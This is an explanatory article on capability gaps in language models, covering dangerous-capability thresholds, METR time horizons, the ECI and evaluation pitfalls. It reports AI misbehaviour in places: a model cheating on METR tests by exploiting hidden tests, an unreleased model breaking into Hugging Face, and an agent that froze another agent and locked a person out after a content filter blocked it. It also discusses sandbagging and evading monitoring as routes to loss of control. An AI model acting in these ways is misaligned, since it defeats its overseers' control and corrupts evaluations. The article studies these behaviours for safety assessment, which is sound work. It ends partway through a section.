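# Capability gaps in language models and forecasts of dangerous AI

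## What is a capability gap, and which capabilities count as dangerous?

A capability gap is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and what a stated milestone or harm would require. The term is mostly used for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models on huge amounts of text, and the models can now also run code, search files and operate other software. A model that uses such tools over many steps to do a task is called an agent. Researchers, developers and governments study capability gaps because models that write useful software may later help with cyber attacks or weapons, or act outside anyone's control, and the gaps are one of the few clues to when that might happen.

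The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the software tasks that they manage to complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI. In November METR published harder tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. The software tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly, for instance by running tests on the code, but there is no such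 check for whether an idea for an evaluation is good.

### A relation between a model and a bar

A capability gap is the distance between what a model can do and a given threshold, so the same model can be past one threshold and far below another. OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Two months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested Astra on GDPx, a set of long assignments in 11 fields from chip design to law, each with an eight-hour limit. Astra completed 9.6% of them, according to Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12%, and every model scored zero in law. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which by OpenAI's own figures beats the older Astra by 5.2 points on a different test of professional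 work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The gap to doing all office work is probably a little smaller now, but it is still wide.

Researchers use the term jaggedness to describe how a model's abilities vary greatly across tasks that people find similarly hard. This variation appears even within one occupation. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report on the company's own research, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

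Language models' abilities are uneven, so general statements about how far AI lags behind people are nearly useless for judging danger. A model that fails every legal assignment may still be able to attack a bank's computers. A threshold for dangerous capability also has to include a success rate. An attacker who can try a thousand times may be satisfied with a model that works once in a hundred attempts, but a firm that wants to hand its accounts over to a model needs it to succeed more than nine times in ten.

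### Capability, propensity and deployment

Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, may involve better prompts, extra tools, more computing power or further training on similar tasks. Propensity is what the model tends to do, for instance whether it cheats or breaks rules to finish a job. Deployment covers where the model runs, who may use it and what it can access. A model able to break into a server does no damage if it never tries, or if it runs on a machine with no network connection.

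Evaluators often study one of these at a time. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

In practice, a model's propensities affect its capability scores. METR (2026) also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured capability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. On GDPx, by contrast, safety filters that block work on sensitive subjects lowered the scores of Astra and Opus 5.5. Tamindir notes that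 Astra moves into first place when SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Only a lack of ability is a capability gap, but a low score can also come from a refusal or a filter.

All three came together in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

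While a capability gap is wide, a developer can defend the use of a model by arguing that it is unable to cause the harm in question, whatever its propensities or its users' intentions (an inability argument). Once the gap closes, the developer has to rely on good behaviour or on outside controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, reports that the company now keeps its strongest models in monitored, sealed-off computing environments during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to gain time to meet its safety standards.

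### Four dangers

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a model, or a person using it, cause large-scale harm. Four dangers dominate the discussion.

The dangerous capability closest to current products is cyber attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes two ways a model may cause harm. It may enable people who lack the skill to carry out serious attacks, or it may increase the damage that attackers can do, for example by automating the search for flaws and the writing of programs that exploit them.

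People would probably still do much of the work of making biological and chemical weapons, at least in the laboratory, so the relevant measure is misuse uplift, which is how much using a model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act compared with not using it. Whether a capability counts as dangerous therefore depends on the person as well as the model, because an expert may gain little from advice that would help a beginner complete a decisive step. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

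In a loss of control, an autonomous system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Bengio and colleagues class this as a malfunction, and it can happen without a malicious user. A model would need several abilities at once, such as copying itself to other computers, evading monitoring and continuing to obtain computing power. It would also need a propensity to use these abilities, or a person who told it to.

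The last danger is runaway automation of AI research. Developers already use AI to build AI, and OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI accelerating the development of future AI systems. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which yields a more capable model. The loop can weaken at any step. For example, if researchers get more work done with AI than without it (a labour speed-up), progress does not speed up equally if experiments must wait for scarce computing power.

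Faster research is harmful mainly because it brings the other three dangers sooner. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months. Defences against those dangers would then have to be ready within months.

### How developers set thresholds

The large developers have written policies that set out in advance how they will respond as these capabilities appear. A threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which such a policy requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary.

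OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The requirement that a risk be measurable can keep a danger off the main list because nobody knows how to test for it. Autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on a test) are both central to loss of control, but OpenAI put them in a separate group of "Research Categories", for which it was still developing threat models and tests, The Decoder reported.

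Each tracked area has two levels. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and it must also have them during development for a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at that level.

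Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly sets a threshold for AI research, defined by "dramatic acceleration". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. All three companies describe specific abilities rather than a broad fear, and attach duties to them, but the descriptions leave much to judgement, such as how many systems count as "many" and how much acceleration is "dramatic". Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed its AI research threshold, in a comment quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

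A developer may also have to act before it knows whether a model has a dangerous capability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it did not reach a firm conclusion until 1 September. Constantin reported that by then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

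### Two yardsticks: the time horizon and the ECI

Thresholds describe particular abilities. To follow progress over years, forecasters lean on two broader measures.

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR staff introduced it in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them. The typical time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the task's length. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

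probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

METR gives the example of a many-hour task in which someone debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

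The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, as readers often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of METR's results, Astra and other recent models had reached tasks of about a working week by November 2026.

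A week here means a week for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who has been at the firm for two years knows things about it that no task description contains. The question of whether models can learn such things on the job is one of continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training has ended.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more ground and says less about any one kind of work. It gives each model a single score, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and that

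score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

where α<sub>b</sub> reflects how widely the difficulty of the questions on a benchmark varies. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, two models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

The scale needs a fixed point, so the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, is set to 0 and its slope to 1. In a question of this type, a model might read that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and have to choose which of the two is too large. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The published ECI rescales these numbers, and Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.

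Both formulas subtract difficulty from ability, which gives a simple form of capability gap. However, neither scale shows where a real harm would fall. For example, nobody has measured the *D* of an attack on a power grid. The ECI also smooths out jaggedness by design. Ho and colleagues concede that one number cannot fully describe a model, and they found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, their capability scores correlate closely with the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.85), which suggests that the two measures reflect much of the same general progress.

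### Timelines, and the two quantities behind them

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone is reached. People often leave out the milestone in conversation, and thezvi asks about it in a heading in *Quickly, There's No Time*: "Time Until What?"

The choice of capability can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. These forecasts are old by the field's standards, but the 69-year gap comes from a single survey and reflects a change of milestone. Sarma and colleagues stress that even people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach different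 conclusions. A much narrower milestone now attracting attention is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines as an AI that a company would choose over its whole human research staff.

Once forecasters have named the milestone, the forecast depends on the size of the gap and how fast it closes. Suppose a milestone needs a time horizon 32 times as long as today's. The horizon must then double five times, which takes 20 months if it doubles every four months. Someone who thinks the milestone needs only 8 times today's horizon would predict 12 months from the same trend, and someone who accepts the factor of 32 but expects a doubling every eight months would predict 40.

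New evidence can change estimates of both the size of a gap and the speed at which it is closing. In November 2026 METR reported that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, and Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought and that the field was moving towards it faster. If better models speed up the research that produces better models, the doubling time shrinks as the gap to full automation narrows, so dividing the gap by the current rate of progress gives a date that is too late.

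## What can the strongest models still not do?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked experts inside and outside its staff what still keeps language models from automating most cognitive labour. It identified eight limitations from their answers, a literature review and a workshop. Its summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six of them: work that is hard to verify, long tasks, complex environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight.

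AISI mostly interviewed people who expect that scaling up much the same kind of model with more data and computing power will be enough. Researchers who think AI needs a different design would probably have named other obstacles. The list also predates the 2026 results, and parts of it are now out of date.

### Long tasks

AISI reported that people still did better than AI on tasks that took more than a few hours, but warned that this could soon change. It has since changed for software tasks.

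METR has had trouble writing tasks fast enough to keep up with the models. It can estimate a model's time horizon only if its collection includes tasks the model fails, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. The collection METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer. It was already nearly saturated by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In the spring the best model reached a time horizon of about 17 hours, and METR said it could no longer measure accurately at that length, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026).

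The study that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November adds tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. The horizon of the best models, now about a working week, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to The Information, which Faisal cites. METR's earlier chart had a doubling time of about four months, and AISI used seven. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with eightfold at four months and just over threefold at seven. AISI's extrapolation reached month-long tasks by 2030. A month is two doublings from a working week, so the newer trend would get there around the middle of 2027 if it continues.

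The figure of a week is still rough. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, and most of the evidence comes from software and related technical work. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the ECI instead and got 30 to 40 hours, which agrees well with METR's figure. Naam discusses Todd's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. But One Useful Thing mentions other studies that point to 17 weeks or more, and Naam stresses that agents inside OpenAI and Google are reliable only on far shorter tasks.

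### Work that is hard to check

AISI attributes the gap between mathematics or coding and most other work to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely. A computer can repeat this process millions of times if it can recognise success automatically. Developers can't do this for a business strategy, because the results may take years to appear and may have other causes.

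METR's November study tried to measure this gap directly, using two kinds of task that require judgement and matter for automating AI research. One was designing new evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' work useful. Yet according to Newsroom America, METR rates Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with none of the work being useful, but the bar may represent a competent design, and METR's staff may want more than competence before they run an evaluation. Faisal gives a stricter account, in which no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work.

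In the other task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this type, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in September, when it examined Opus 5.5 before release. The test draws on a collection of rated arguments. Grading arguments may matter more for future progress than writing them. If a model could tell good arguments from bad ones as reliably as an expert, it could serve as the missing automatic check, and developers could then train other models on philosophy or strategy much as they now train them on code.

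Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied how people test AI, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each data point is slow and expensive to collect with human judges, who may disagree.

Writing is a good example of that last problem. One Useful Thing still calls AI "quite a bad long-form writer", even though AI went from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems in the same period. The journalist Kelsey Piper has been trying to get models to write detective fiction in the style of the 1920s and 1930s. She gives them the lead-up to a scene from an obscure book, and finds that they do better when she asks them to predict the next scene than when she asks them to write it. She ranks Astra far ahead of the others. thezvi pairs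 her comment with one from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who thinks Google's Gemini Neon is great at writing. AISI suggested treating wins in essay prizes with official judges as a sign of progress. Something like that is probably needed, because well-informed readers disagree about which model writes best.

### Messy environments

Real jobs involve other people, unexpected obstacles and competing priorities. AISI gives two examples of models failing under these conditions. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine, which did not make a profit. In AI Village, teams of agents take on goals such as raising money for charity.

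These examples involve older models. The closest recent measure is GDPx, where the best model completed 12% of the long professional assignments in November. These assignments are still tidier than a job, because each comes with a brief and a time limit. OpenAI's researchers give agents more ordinary work, and the company estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This gap is therefore narrowing, although the researchers may also have changed what they delegate.

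Agents can also respond to an obstacle in ways nobody wanted. Sy Campos, who works at a start-up that uses a group of cooperating agents, described a case in a post that thezvi relays. A colleague asked about an old software vulnerability to test a security product, and a content filter stopped the lead agent. Another agent, running on Astra 6.2, took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the colleague out of his main means of controlling it. This is one anecdote, but a self-contained benchmark task would rarely produce this sort of trouble.

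### Reliability

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps will finish a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time, if the errors are independent and it never notices them. AISI therefore treats unreliability as both a limitation in itself and a cause of failure on long tasks. It also cautions that errors don't always show inability. Models may state falsehoods because their training rewarded confident answers, or occasionally to deceive deliberately.

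Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success and so doesn't measure reliable performance. He also wanted figures for 95% and 99%. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum essay from July, puts Claude Mythos at 50% success on tasks of about 17 hours, 80% on tasks of about three hours, and 99% on tasks of four minutes.

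These numbers fit METR's formula fairly well. The values for 50% and 80% imply a slope β of about 0.8 (using natural logarithms), which predicts a 99% horizon of just over three minutes. The drop from 17 hours at 50% to four minutes at 99% is a factor of about 250, or eight doublings. If the curve keeps its shape and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would take almost two and a half years to reach 17 hours.

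The essay proposes a second pass as a partial remedy. If a model makes a mistake 10% of the time, a second pass that catches nine in ten mistakes cuts the error rate to 1% at twice the cost. This works only if the second pass doesn't repeat the first one's errors, and the essay also says that copies of a model tend to converge on the same ideas. Human review remains common for this reason. At OpenAI, assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

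### Adaptability and the "Definition of AGI" profile

A language model has to take in what an employee would learn on the job through its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Windows of a million tokens (word fragments) exist, but they are expensive, and *Current Limitations of LLMs* describes how models get worse at recalling a single fact from so much text, and worse still at combining several. Developers also have models summarise earlier work to save space, but the summaries can omit important details or preserve a mistaken assumption. Some of AISI's experts thought that models could not automate most cognitive labour without continual learning.

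The best-known attempt to profile a whole model, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), also found the largest gap in memory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of intelligence tests on people. The ten areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each area counts for 10% of the total, and narrower tests within it determine how much of that 10% a model earns.

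GPT-4 scored 27%, with zeros in on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 57% and earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Its only zero was in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can mask this gap with very long context windows, which let a model behave as though it had learned something until the session ends.

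The equal weights are a convention, and a single total can mislead, because a model that scores 90% might still forget everything it did the day before. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that proves a famous theorem earns the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5. The profile is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but barely measures superhuman strengths, which may matter most for some dangers.

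GPT-5's weak vision score and incomplete reasoning score date from 2025, and at least one related gap has since shrunk very fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. *Current Limitations of LLMs* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 10% in July 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% on the same day with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing context. Most of that difference apparently came from better handling of what the model had already seen, so memory may have limited Astra more than vision did.

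Some gaps are partly due to price. Marcus said, for example, that models couldn't watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. *Current Limitations of LLMs* calculates that an hour of high-definition video at 60 frames a second takes 432 million tokens, which would cost a little over $2,000 at $5 per million. Using fewer frames would cost less, and prices keep falling.

### Original insight and the mathematics of 2026

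Most of AISI's experts agreed that models failed to produce original insights of scientific value. Agents built to write research papers mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting ones. The events of 2026 have cast more doubt on this limitation than on any other in the list.

In July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, said he had solved the Jacobian conjecture using Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The effort reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. Mathematicians think the Navier–Stokes proof appears correct but have not fully vetted it, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher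 claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported in November. Its originality is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said OpenAI took the same route that he and Alpöge had been following, and others accuse the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In October it posted hundreds more solutions to open problems.

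The Riemann hypothesis is a stronger case. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of ½. If so, the number of primes below any given value can differ from a standard estimate by only a limited amount. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof after about six weeks of work. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

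A Lean proof can still fail if its final theorem is not the one the author claims, or if the code contains hidden assumptions. On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's wording, and separate programs had then checked the proof. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also verified it on his computer and knew of at least three other successful checks. Alpöge also claims to have proved the much broader generalised Riemann hypothesis,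 but the organisations' statement covers only the classical one.

Anthropic played little part in the announcement and at first declined to comment. In August it had said that it did not expect the methods Claude was then using to lead to a proof. It has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi. As of early December, no journal had published a human-readable account, and the Clay Institute had not decided about the prize. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

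So the theorem is almost certainly true, but it is harder to tell how much of the insight was Claude's. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude supplied the decisive step, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system, using a property that is hard to find in the whole numbers, and the theta lifts take the place of that property. Alpöge works for Anthropic and published his account a day after the company's shares began trading, though the account does not flatter him, since he admits that he has not mastered all of the mathematics. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis who had not yet seen a manuscript, doubted that any human was about to find such a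 proof.

AISI's finding no longer holds for mathematics, but the evidence is much weaker in other fields. METR had six models attempt the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and allowed each run up to $10,000. The models started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated that a 1% gain would take a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it considers this very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle and praised one as clever, but many weren't very original. The test did not include Astra or Opus 5.5.

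OpenAI's staff also attribute the key ideas behind Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly to people, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had developed some solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff still believe they are better than the models at choosing what to investigate, but one was not at all sure this would last long.

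The difference is probably in how quickly the work can be checked. The Riemann hypothesis was a precise question that someone else had asked, and Lean could reject every false step immediately. A researcher who picks a direction for the next model may have to wait months to learn whether it was a good one. Models can evidently produce original ideas when the problem is fixed and a computer can test the answer, but there is little sign yet that they choose problems well.

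### The gaps in late 2026

The table adds spatial reasoning and long-form writing to AISI's six limitations. The dates are those of the measurement or report.

| Limitation | Latest measure | Date | Is it shrinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-verify work | METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful; Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" (Newsroom America) | November 2026 | Yes, but the trend is hard to measure |
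| Long tasks | About a working week, mostly in software (Faisal) | November 2026 | Yes, with a doubling about every 3.6 months |
| Messy environments | Best model completed 12% of GDPx assignments | November 2026 | Probably, judging by agents' results at OpenAI |
| Reliability | Claude Mythos had 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes (*Current Limitations of LLMs*) | July 2026 | Yes, but about eight doublings behind the 50% horizon |
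| Adaptability | GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 2025 | Unclear; longer context windows hide the gap |
| Original insight | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude (IBTimes Australia); key ideas behind Astra mostly human (iXBT) | November 2026 | Yes in mathematics; little evidence for choosing research directions |
| Spatial reasoning | Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with standard software (ARC Prize Foundation) | September 2026 | Yes, very fast |
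| Long-form writing | No agreed test; still poor according to One Useful Thing | 2026 | Disputed |

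## Can a test show that a dangerous capability is missing?

Most of the gaps in the table above were inferred from tasks that models failed. A model that breaks into a test server gives fairly strong evidence that it has the ability, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it doesn't. The evaluator may have given poor instructions or stopped the model too early, the task may have been faulty, or the model may not have tried. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, point out that developers can prove a dangerous capability by demonstrating it, while its absence is much harder to establish.

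### Elicitation

According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on who might misuse the model. A light effort may be enough if the concern is a beginner typing questions into a chat window, but a state's hackers would work much harder. The most demanding standard combines careful prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work as an agent, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). Evaluators should keep trying variations on practice tasks until spurious failures stop and extra effort brings little improvement.

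Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best single check for a missing capability. If a model still can't do a task after training on worked examples of it, the model probably lacks the ability. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because a model that never finds a successful approach during training has no successes to learn from.

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a capability if the examples are too few or too similar, or if the model can do the task in a way that the examples don't show. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have better examples than any evaluator has, such as a private database of software flaws.

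### The harness

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes on each observation, carries out the model's actions and determines how much of the session the model can still see. The harness can make a large difference to the score. In ARC-AGI-3 results from the same day, Astra got 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session.

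Those two scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* allow a comparison at equal settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made a bigger difference than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the higher-scoring runs were also cheaper.

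OpenAI had found the likely cause in July, when it investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same effect.

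The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize keeps the standard one because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Someone assessing danger should care more about the higher score, since an attacker would use whatever software works best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledged making the same mistake in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

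### Too small a budget

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use, to keep tests affordable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps well above the usual levels. The team, mostly from AISI, let models submit up to 999 answers per run and summarised earlier work whenever it nearly filled the context window.

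The benefit of a larger token budget varied greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though this figure comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, the gain was 11.9 points. But nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, added just 0.3 points, and a far larger increase on the medical test HealthBench also added 0.3. A small budget can therefore explain some failures much better than others.

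Cyber attacks belong to the second group. McFadyen and colleagues studied ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. In an earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That price would hardly deter a criminal. Evaluators spend far more because they must run many tasks several times each.

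AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In its hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer who tested only at the lower budget might wrongly place that model below a threshold.

Newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A budget cap that evaluators chose for 2025 models may therefore hide more of what 2026 models can do.

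Extra attempts also help more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the software indicated whether each one was right, and 9 points when it did not. A hacker gets this feedback easily because an exploit either works or fails. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would often need slow, expensive laboratory work to get it, so extra attempts by the model probably help less there.

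### Tests that reject correct answers

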